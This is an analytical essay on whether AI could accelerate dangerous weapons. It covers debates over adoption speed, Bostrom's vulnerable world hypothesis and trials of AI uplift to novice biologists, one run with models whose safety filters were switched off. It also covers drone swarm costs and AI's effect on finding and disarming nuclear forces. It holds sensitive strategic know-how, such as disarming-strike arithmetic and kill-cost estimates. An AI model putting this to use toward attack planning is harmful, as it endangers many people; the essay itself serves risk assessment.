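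Dangerous work takes longer still, because developers can't learn quickly from mistakes that hurt people. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took more than two decades, because a car that isn't yet safe can practise on public roads only under tight limits. Success in testing can also be misleading. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

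Narayanan and Kapoor also think some knowledge is hard for AI to obtain, however fast it is. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. Discoveries about medicine or economic policy may need experiments on people, and societies will limit how many of those they allow. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that these obstacles would remain even if AI learned to improve its own design, since they lie outside the AI. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank list such limits at every stage, from researchers pursuing the same popular ideas to laws and norms that have to change before a technology can spread.

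Their evidence from AI itself is more open to dispute. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and hours of use are an imperfect measure of AI's importance, since an official might consult an AI for ten minutes about a decision that affects millions of people.

The argument is persuasive as a forecast about the whole economy. It is less reassuring about the balance of power between two states, which may depend on how fast one laboratory and a few military units adopt a technology, even if most organisations adopt it slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay excludes military AI because much of it is secret and it may develop differently. In the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan also say that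 attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They hope stronger defences will limit misuse instead. Slow adoption could even make things worse if it delayed defenders, such as hospitals, more than attackers.

### How far the slow steps could shrink

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. Few hospitals may have bought a good sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to organise it. The group, which expects AI to advance very quickly, thinks the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites contracts worth $800 million that the American defence department signed with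 four AI companies in 2025.

AI companies adopt their own models quickly. The evidence that armed forces do the same is much weaker, because signing a contract is only the start of adoption. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is like a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Such uses can spread in months, but they may not bring the large gains that come from reorganising the work.

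The AI Futures Project also questions whether AI needs decades of practice. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken so long only because AI learned inefficiently, and future systems may need much less experience. This is a fair objection to treating twenty years as a fixed limit. But an AI that learns to drive quickly would still have to prove that it drives safely. Regulators have reason to demand more evidence from it than from a teenager, because the same software may control thousands of cars and its faults could endanger many more people.

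Simulation could replace some of the testing. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, and engineers use similarly complex simulations to design weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could plan each remaining experiment very carefully and learn more from it, so researchers would need fewer. The time saved depends on how well people already understand what they are simulating. An AI that learns from past results is most reliable when a new design resembles old ones, so a radically new weapon would need more physical tests than an improved version of a familiar one.

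Robots could speed up manufacturing, and eventually build more robots and factories. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. It predicts that growth in robot production would start fairly gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots. The AI Futures Project also thinks adoption faces more obstacles where it requires robots and new factories, although it expects AI to help overcome them. Most weapons would therefore probably still come from factories much like today's for the first few years after human-level AI arrived.

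Urgency has already shortened slow steps without help from AI. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so faster design could have saved almost no time. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The company and the government saved years by overlapping the trials and manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The Manhattan Project went from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima in three years, partly because the American government built enormous factories before scientists had finished designing the bomb. It also dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that design in a full explosion.

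If wartime urgency and better simulation cut testing in the hypothetical weapon programme from three years to one, and halved the time for manufacture and training, the total would fall from about six years to two and a half. The country would get its weapon almost four times as fast as it would without AI or urgency, which could be enough to surprise a rival still working at its peacetime pace. But spies and satellites may notice a country buying materials, building factories and hiring workers to make thousands of missiles in a hurry. A team using AI to find a new way of breaking codes would be harder to spot, because it needs only a data centre, which looks the same from above whatever its computers are doing.

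## Cheaper weapons in more hands

A satellite that might spot a new missile factory won't spot five people working in a rented building. Groups that small have rarely been able to kill on a huge scale, because doing so has needed a state's money, staff and skill. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, for example, employed tens of thousands of people. A state that can afford such a programme also has cities to lose, so other states can deter it. People who want to kill as many others as possible and don't mind dying are much harder to deter, and have mostly been held back by a lack of means.

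AI could give more people some of the expertise they need to make or use weapons. It can't supply the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear bomb needs, so nuclear weapons would probably stay out of reach. Biological and chemical weapons depend less on rare materials and more on skill. Drones are already cheap, but they usually need trained pilots.

### A world where destruction is easy

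Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a world whose physics lets anyone set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban the teaching of physics and confiscate glass, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret, and some glass would never be found. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities.

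Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, the urn contains at least one black ball, and somebody will eventually draw it if technology keeps advancing. Devastation would then be extremely likely unless the world had become much better at policing and at global cooperation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. That death toll is more than a hundred times Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe.

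Bostrom calls the imaginary bomb a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with apocalyptic motives would probably bring civilisation down. The more damage each use does, the less easy the technology has to be. If five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if they could instead make a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release.

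Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the solution. Bostrom argues that general protection against easy mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everybody, which would give governments great power over their citizens. For biology, he suggests milder measures, such as background checks on some laboratory staff and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

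### How many people would try

A simple formula shows why the number of capable people matters:

expected attempts a year = people able × share who would try in a year

Suppose that, in a given year, one in a million of the people able to cause mass death would try to. If 10,000 people are able to, there would be one attempt a century on average. If AI raises that number to a million and people become no more violent, there would be one attempt a year.

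AI changes the first input. The second is almost unknown, and the answer depends on it just as much.

| People able | Attempts a year if 1 in 100 million would try | If 1 in a million would try | If 1 in 100,000 would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

A peaceful record among a small number of experts is weak evidence about what would happen if many more people had the same ability. Suppose 10,000 people had been able to cause mass death for the past 30 years and none had tried. If one in 100,000 would try each year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attempts, so a much higher share looks unlikely. But if a million people had the ability and the same share tried, there would be about ten attempts a year.

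The share of capable people who would try to use a biological weapon might also change as their number grows. Most people who could make one today spent years training as scientists, usually for ordinary reasons, and have careers to lose. Someone without that training who decided to commit mass murder this way would first need years to learn how, and might give up or attract attention. If AI made the training unnecessary, people could acquire the ability after deciding to kill, and the share might rise. But most people who set out to kill strangers use guns, bombs or vehicles, and many of them may have no interest in a slow and uncertain laboratory project, even with expert help.

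Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replied to Bostrom that governments could try to reduce the share of people with apocalyptic motives through deradicalisation. In the formula, cutting that share tenfold would cancel out a tenfold increase in the number of capable people. But the share is so small and poorly known that it would be hard to tell whether a programme had worked.

Most attempts would presumably fail. If one in a hundred succeeded, one attempt a year would lead to one success a century on average. An AI that helped people start an attempt might also make it more likely to succeed. If it raised the success rate to one in ten, one attempt a year would lead to one success a decade.

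### Biology on a screen

AI is already very good at answering questions about biology. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored an average of 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Novices with AI scored much lower than they would have by copying the AI's answers, possibly because someone who doesn't know a subject can ask the wrong question or reject the right answer.

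*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. In one study of eight sets of such tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Earlier experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 had found little or no benefit over the internet in planning biological attacks. Specialised models can now design working proteins and even whole viruses that infect bacteria. However, Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

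In chemistry, too, designing a weapon is easier than making one. Researchers once changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates. To use one as a weapon, somebody would still have to make the chemical and spread it. Chemical weapons also don't reproduce, so killing a million people would take an enormous quantity, whereas a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it was released.

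### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025 with safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet. For eight weeks they worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and set goals without explaining how to reach them.

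Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks. The main result was that AI made no detectable difference, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or made it more than two and a half times as high. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

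Other results point to a modest benefit. In the easiest core task, growing human cells, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. People with AI also got further through each task on average. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

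The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they worked only four hours a day, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help, restrictions that a determined group wouldn't have.

### Was the problem hands or advice?

One explanation for the result is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing something or watching it done. A beginner can read that cells must be kept free of contamination, but it is harder to learn from text what healthy cells look like. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

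The AI also gave bad advice. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, found frequent wrong answers in the participants' conversations with the AI. It includes an example in which a 2026 model gives the right advice where a 2025 model gave the wrong advice.

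If beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, better chatbots would help only a little, but if they failed because of bad advice, the trial's result could already be out of date. The cell-growing task gives some support to the second explanation. Experts had expected it to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of those with only the internet managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor protection. Even so, about 19 in 20 of the trial's participants failed to complete the core tasks, although everything they needed was in the room.

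Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the first trial says that studies this deep often take longer than the time between commercial releases. Governments and companies therefore have to base decisions about current models on old trials and quick tests.

AI still seems weak at another part of laboratory work, choosing what to try next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The test is small, comes from a company in the field,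 and marks agents against what the laboratory did, so it may penalise some sensible alternatives. But a group trying to make a weapon would face many such decisions without anyone to give it hints.

Robots might eventually reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. For now, few would-be attackers have access to such a robot, and a company that rents out automated laboratories can check what its customers are making.

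### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a private group that tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempted attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. With purer sarin and a better way of spreading it, the cult could have killed far more people.

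One group's failures can't settle how much of the barrier it faced was knowledge and how much was practical skill. Many people take the case as evidence that skill is a strong barrier, since even a rich group with scientists couldn't do what a state could. But some of the cult's failures look like failures of knowledge. Its anthrax, for example, was a vaccine strain harmless to people. A competent adviser might have caught that mistake, and AI could be such an adviser. The cult also worked in secret and in a hurry, which an AI wouldn't have changed.

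The case does show that some people would try. Bostrom argues that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The case also suggests that counting individuals may be misleading, because a few people with apocalyptic motives can recruit others who have the skills. Chan and colleagues similarly expect AI to help an organised group more than a lone attacker, who would still lack equipment and practice.

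### What experts and developers have concluded

Forecasters expected AI to help beginners more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median respondent predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI in the trial would finish the core tasks. The virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 40 per cent.

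Before the results came out, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Forecasters put the risk at 0.7 per cent when asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models had found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. In the attempts formula, five times as many capable people would make five times as many attempts. Forecasters expected a smaller increase, perhaps because they thought motives and materials would still hold attackers back. Their figure also includes laboratory accidents, which novices with chatbots would do little to increase.

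AI developers have been more cautious. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. That is much weaker than showing that the models would help. In June 2026 Anthropic went further, saying that without safeguards its Mythos 5 model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

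Anthropic's tests suggest that people with training also benefit from AI. In one test reported in 2026, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 for their written plans, while those with only the internet scored 0.37, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. If this pattern holds in the laboratory, AI may at first improve the chances of people who are already partly capable more than it creates new attackers. Far fewer people have such skills, but each of them is more dangerous, especially if they work in a laboratory that holds dangerous material.

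Safeguards on commercial models do little about models that anyone can download. In an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Removing dangerous data before training helps only partly, because other people can add it back. The makers of Evo 2, a genetic model, left out data on viruses that infect humans, but researchers later trained the model on such data and recovered a modest ability to recognise dangerous variants.

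A better place to stop an attacker may be where a design becomes a physical object. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences, but these checks may miss unfamiliar designs produced by AI. Defenders are also using AI. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to find vaccines and medicines faster, with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But as with Moderna's vaccine, even a quickly designed medicine takes months to test and manufacture, and an outbreak can spread in that time.

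### Drones in very large numbers

One small drone can usually kill only a few people, so a mass killing with drones would take a very large number of them. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examined whether swarms of autonomous weapons could kill at least a million people across several regions within a few years. It concluded that this was unlikely in the near future, mainly because of cost and production limits.

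Maas and colleagues discussed an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that a small killer drone might cost $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. They thought swarms would probably be somewhat less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction, but possibly easier to obtain, because they don't require tightly controlled materials. They also cited a 2019 forecast that militaries worldwide would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

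The war in Ukraine has made that forecast look very low. Ukrainian officials said the country produced more than two million drones in 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Most were simple machines costing roughly $400 to $500 each, which a pilot steers through a video link. They are much smaller than most of the drones in the forecast, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the numbers are large enough to meet Maas and colleagues' threshold.

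AI has so far replaced only part of the pilot's work. By 2025, some Ukrainian drones could follow a target by themselves for the last few hundred metres after a pilot had selected it. This helps because jamming often cuts the radio link just before a drone arrives. If software could also find the targets and fly the whole route, one person could launch hundreds of drones, and the supply of trained pilots would no longer limit the size of an attack.

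Defences have improved too, but they haven't fully caught up. Russia and Ukraine both jam radio signals, hang nets over roads and send up cheap drones to ram other drones. Attackers have responded by controlling some drones through long optical fibres, which can't be jammed. In early 2025, analysts estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

These figures allow a rough check of the 2023 conclusion. If each drone cost $500 and one in five killed someone, killing a million people would take five million drones and $2.5 billion, excluding delivery. Ukraine planned to buy roughly that many drones in a single year. Another author whom Maas and colleagues cite suggested that drones would have to cost less than $1 each before swarms this deadly became practical, but that threshold now looks much too low. For a large state, cost and production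 are no longer convincing obstacles.

The conclusion may still be right for other reasons. Small drones typically fly only ten or twenty kilometres, so an attacker would have to move millions of them close to cities in several parts of the world without anyone noticing. After the first wave, people would stay indoors and far fewer drones would find a victim. A state that could organise such an attack could probably kill as many people with weapons it already has, and it would face the same threat of retaliation either way.

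A small group couldn't afford five million drones, but it might afford a thousand. At the same prices and success rate, they would cost $500,000 and kill about 200 people, about as many as some of the worst terrorist bombings. Without AI, the group would need dozens of skilled pilots, any of whom might talk to the police. Maas and colleagues also consider attacks on targets whose destruction would do wider damage, such as power stations and narrow shipping canals. They were unsure whether even these attacks could kill a million people, and noted that such attacks wouldn't necessarily require autonomous weapons.

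## Finding and disarming nuclear forces

Nuclear states deter each other only while each keeps its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A disarming strike is an attempt to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. If AI made such a strike likely to succeed, or led leaders to believe it would, it could weaken deterrence.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argue that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to protect. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, lists the three main methods of protection. Hardening means putting missiles in reinforced underground silos. Concealment means hiding them, usually on submarines or on large trucks that can move around. Redundancy means having so many weapons, of several kinds, that an attacker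 is unlikely to destroy them all.

Some countries can rely on the size of their arsenals much more than others. The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one* cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them deployed with operational forces. The table combines SIPRI's figure for China's deployed warheads with estimates from Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

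| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Warheads deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | about 620 | up to 34 |

The low figure for deployed warheads suggests that China stores most of its warheads in peacetime. But its arsenal is growing faster than any other. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China is still developing three new silo fields and building more silos for an older missile, the DF-5.

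### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If an attacker has the same chance of destroying each weapon, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, then

chance that none survives = (chance of destroying each one)ⁿ

where n is the number of weapons.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
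| 100 launchers | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 launchers | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5 submarines | 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 5 submarines | 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker who can destroy 95 per cent of the launchers has almost no chance of destroying them all. Raising that figure to 99 per cent makes the chance about sixty times higher. AI could therefore have little effect on a disarming strike's chance of success for years, and then quite suddenly have a large one.

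Five submarines are easier to eliminate than 100 launchers because there are fewer of them, but missing one submarine would be worse than missing one launcher, because an American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, most with several warheads. A state with both kinds of weapon is better protected than a state with only one. If an attacker has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers and a 59 per cent chance of destroying all the submarines, its chance of destroying everything is about 22 per cent.

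The chance of success also depends on how much retaliation the attacker would accept. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, a leader willing to accept one surviving would have a 74 per cent chance of success. Few leaders would accept losing a city to disarm a rival, but a leader who expected to lose many cities anyway might.

### Silos

Silos don't move, and satellites can photograph them, so AI adds little to finding them. Silos used to protect missiles because attacking warheads often landed too far away. According to Lieber and Press, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. Matching that in 1985 would have taken about 24 warheads per silo, or more if they interfered with each other. In *Article Review 88*, a review of Lieber and Press's work, Ludvik (2017) explains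 that an exploding warhead can destroy or deflect others aimed at the same place, which is known as fratricide. Lieber and Press think greater accuracy removes this problem, because warheads no longer explode near a silo without destroying it.

China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. If an attacker fired two warheads at each silo, and each warhead independently had a 90 per cent chance of success, about three silos would survive on average and the chance of destroying them all would be 4 per cent. With three warheads per silo, the chance would rise to 73 per cent, but the attack would use 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed.

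Some silos are empty. According to an American assessment in 2025, China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the three new fields. An attacker who doesn't know which silos are loaded has to target them all, so the empty ones work as decoys. AI could help identify the loaded silos by searching years of satellite images for the vehicles and crews that visit them. If it reliably identified 100, an attacker using three warheads on each would need 300.

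Accurate weapons can also destroy silos with smaller explosions, set off high enough to avoid most of the fallout, which might make a strike more tempting. Ludvik adds that leaders who considered attacking an enemy's nuclear arsenal in past crises strongly preferred conventional weapons. So keeping AI out of nuclear weapons wouldn't remove the risk. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that autonomy in other weapons that can attack nuclear forces could also threaten second-strike capability.

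Silos are already vulnerable to a large and accurate arsenal, so AI's effect on deterrence depends mostly on the weapons an attacker can't yet find.

### Tracking mobile launchers

In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since improved and that commanders receive the data much faster. The sensors produce far more data than people can study. AI could search each image as it arrived, compare it with intercepted radio signals and learn the habits of each missile unit. Many copies of the AI could easily divide this work among themselves.

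However, a launcher can keep moving after a satellite has spotted it. Suppose it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If half an hour passes between the last sighting and the explosion, the launcher could be up to 20 kilometres away, and covering that area would take about 44 warheads. After 15 minutes it would take 11, and after five minutes only one or two. Launchers mostly have to stay on roads, so the real numbers would be smaller. But a missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and better analysis would not shorten the flight. The attacker would have to fire from much closer, or keep watching the launcher and correct the missile's aim in flight.

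Watching every launcher in a large country is also much harder than watching a few. Lieber and Press analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads and found the country's mobile missiles highly exposed. As Ludvik notes, they admit in a footnote that this result doesn't carry over to countries as big as Russia and China.

Decoys are a cheap countermeasure. If an attacker can't distinguish 100 launchers from 900 imitations, it has to hit 1,000 targets. Ordinary traffic can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI recognises 99 of the 100 launchers but mistakes one in a hundred of the country's 100,000 large lorries for a launcher. It would report 99 real launchers and about 1,000 false ones. Better sensors would reduce mistakes, but the defender could also keep launchers in tunnels, order their crews to stay off the radio, or jam the attacker's satellites.

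### Finding submarines

Radar and light fade quickly in seawater, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. AI could pick out a faint engine noise among the sounds of waves, whales and cargo ships. It could also steer large numbers of uncrewed craft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) mentions the argument that networks of such craft in the air, on the surface and under water could dramatically improve a state's ability to threaten missile submarines.

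The size of the ocean makes submarines hard to find. Suppose they patrol an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Europe, and a sensor can hear one up to 10 kilometres away. Covering the area would take at least 32,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range at which sensors could recognise a submarine, the minimum would fall to about 8,000. If quieter submarines instead cut the range to 3 kilometres, it would rise to about 350,000. Modest improvements on either side can change the number greatly because it is inversely proportional to the square of the range.

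An attacker doesn't have to search the whole ocean if it can follow each submarine from port. Lieber and Press report that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This is good evidence that submarines can be vulnerable without AI, but weaker evidence about today's submarines, which are generally much quieter. Ludvik observes that secrecy kept Lieber and Press from using current data, so they could show how vulnerable submarines once were and might become, but not how vulnerable they are now. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Snyder and Pelopidas objected that the two had given no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines.

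A submarine force is also harder to eliminate when more of its submarines are at sea. Britain normally keeps one on patrol. An enemy with a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking any given submarine would have a 90 per cent chance of eliminating that patrol, but a 59 per cent chance of sinking all five if there were five. The enemy would also have to sink each submarine before it could fire, and coordinate this with attacks on any other nuclear weapons.

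A navy can mislead anyone listening for its submarines by using small underwater drones that play recordings of them. Longer-range missiles also let a submarine hide in a larger area or stay near home, where friendly ships can drive off anything that follows it. In July 2026 China tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

### Missile defence after a first strike

Missile defences have little chance against a full attack by a large nuclear power, mainly because they would run out of interceptors. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors for stopping long-range missiles in mid-flight. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. If each interceptor independently had a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 49 per cent.

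AI could help a missile defence choose targets and tell warheads from decoys. But above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is almost no air resistance. AI can use only the differences that sensors detect, and an attacker can hide a warhead inside one balloon and release many others that appear equally warm to a distant sensor. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool the other three, so firing four may help less than calculated.

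Defences matter much more after a disarming strike has destroyed most of the victim's weapons. Without defences, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead launchers would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding all retaliation. If its defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each surviving warhead, each launcher would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting the attacker, and the chance of avoiding all retaliation would rise to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. The two capabilities together could therefore make a first strike look feasible, even if each was far from good enough alone.

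According to udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the New York Times that China has to assess whether, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation.

The victim can respond by adding warheads to its missiles. If each missile carried three, the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation would fall from 61 to about 26 per cent. China's Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is also studying how AI could help its missiles get past defences, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

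### Disrupting command networks

Missiles that survive an attack can't deter anyone if their crews can't receive orders to fire. Nuclear command networks connect warning sensors, leaders and launch crews. An attacker could use AI to search these networks' software for flaws, identify the most important sites from radio traffic, and coordinate hacking, jamming and missile strikes so that several links fail at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts especially quickly.

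China's nuclear command system is highly centralised. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a SIPRI survey, cites research finding that launch orders would most likely go straight from the country's top military body to the launch units. This makes launches faster, but silencing a few people or communication links could stop many missiles from being launched. China reduces this risk with underground, road-mobile and airborne command posts.

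Hackers can't reach a link that isn't connected to any network they can enter, and jammers have to overcome several kinds of radio at once. An attacker also can't rehearse against the real system without risking discovery. If the disruption lasts an hour, retaliation may come an hour late. To prevent retaliation altogether, the attacker has to destroy the weapons during that hour or keep the whole network out of action.

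One countermeasure that costs almost nothing is to give commanders written orders in advance. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe, where no hacker can delete it. But arrangements like this give commanders more independence, and a crew whose radio had failed might wrongly conclude that the government was gone.

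### When one failure affects everything

Like the earlier calculation about hacking 50 networks, these calculations assume that the targets survive or fail independently, which can make a disarming strike look much less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose an attacker has a new tracking system with a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If it doesn't, the chance is 90 per cent. The average is about 95 per cent, which would give a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100 if the launchers were independent. The actual chance is about 45 per cent (0.5 × 0.999¹⁰⁰), because the survival of every launcher depends on whether the same system works.

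In the other half of cases, about ten launchers survive and the attacker suffers a devastating retaliation. So an attacker would want to know beforehand whether the system works. The attacker could learn a lot by tracking launchers in peacetime, but not everything, since in a crisis the launchers would leave their usual routes and their owner might bring out previously unseen decoys.

Having different kinds of weapon limits the damage from any one breakthrough. Better analysis of radar images won't help find submarines, nor will better underwater microphones help find truck-mounted launchers. The command network is an exception because all the weapons depend on it. Using the same AI model to plan the launchers' routes and the submarines' patrols would create another shared weakness.

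### Whether hiding will still work

Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to attack nuclear forces and avoid further cuts to its own arsenal. They worry about cuts because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, cutting the number of launchers from 100 to 50 raises the chance of destroying them all from 37 to 61 per cent. They think powerful countries can still protect their weapons well enough to deter an attack, but weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle to do so.

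In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI would also be good at deception and could make it harder to know what is happening in a war. If so, it might help the side hiding its weapons more than the side searching for them. A state can test its decoys on its own AI and keep changing them until they work, while an attacker has to identify the real weapons correctly almost every time.

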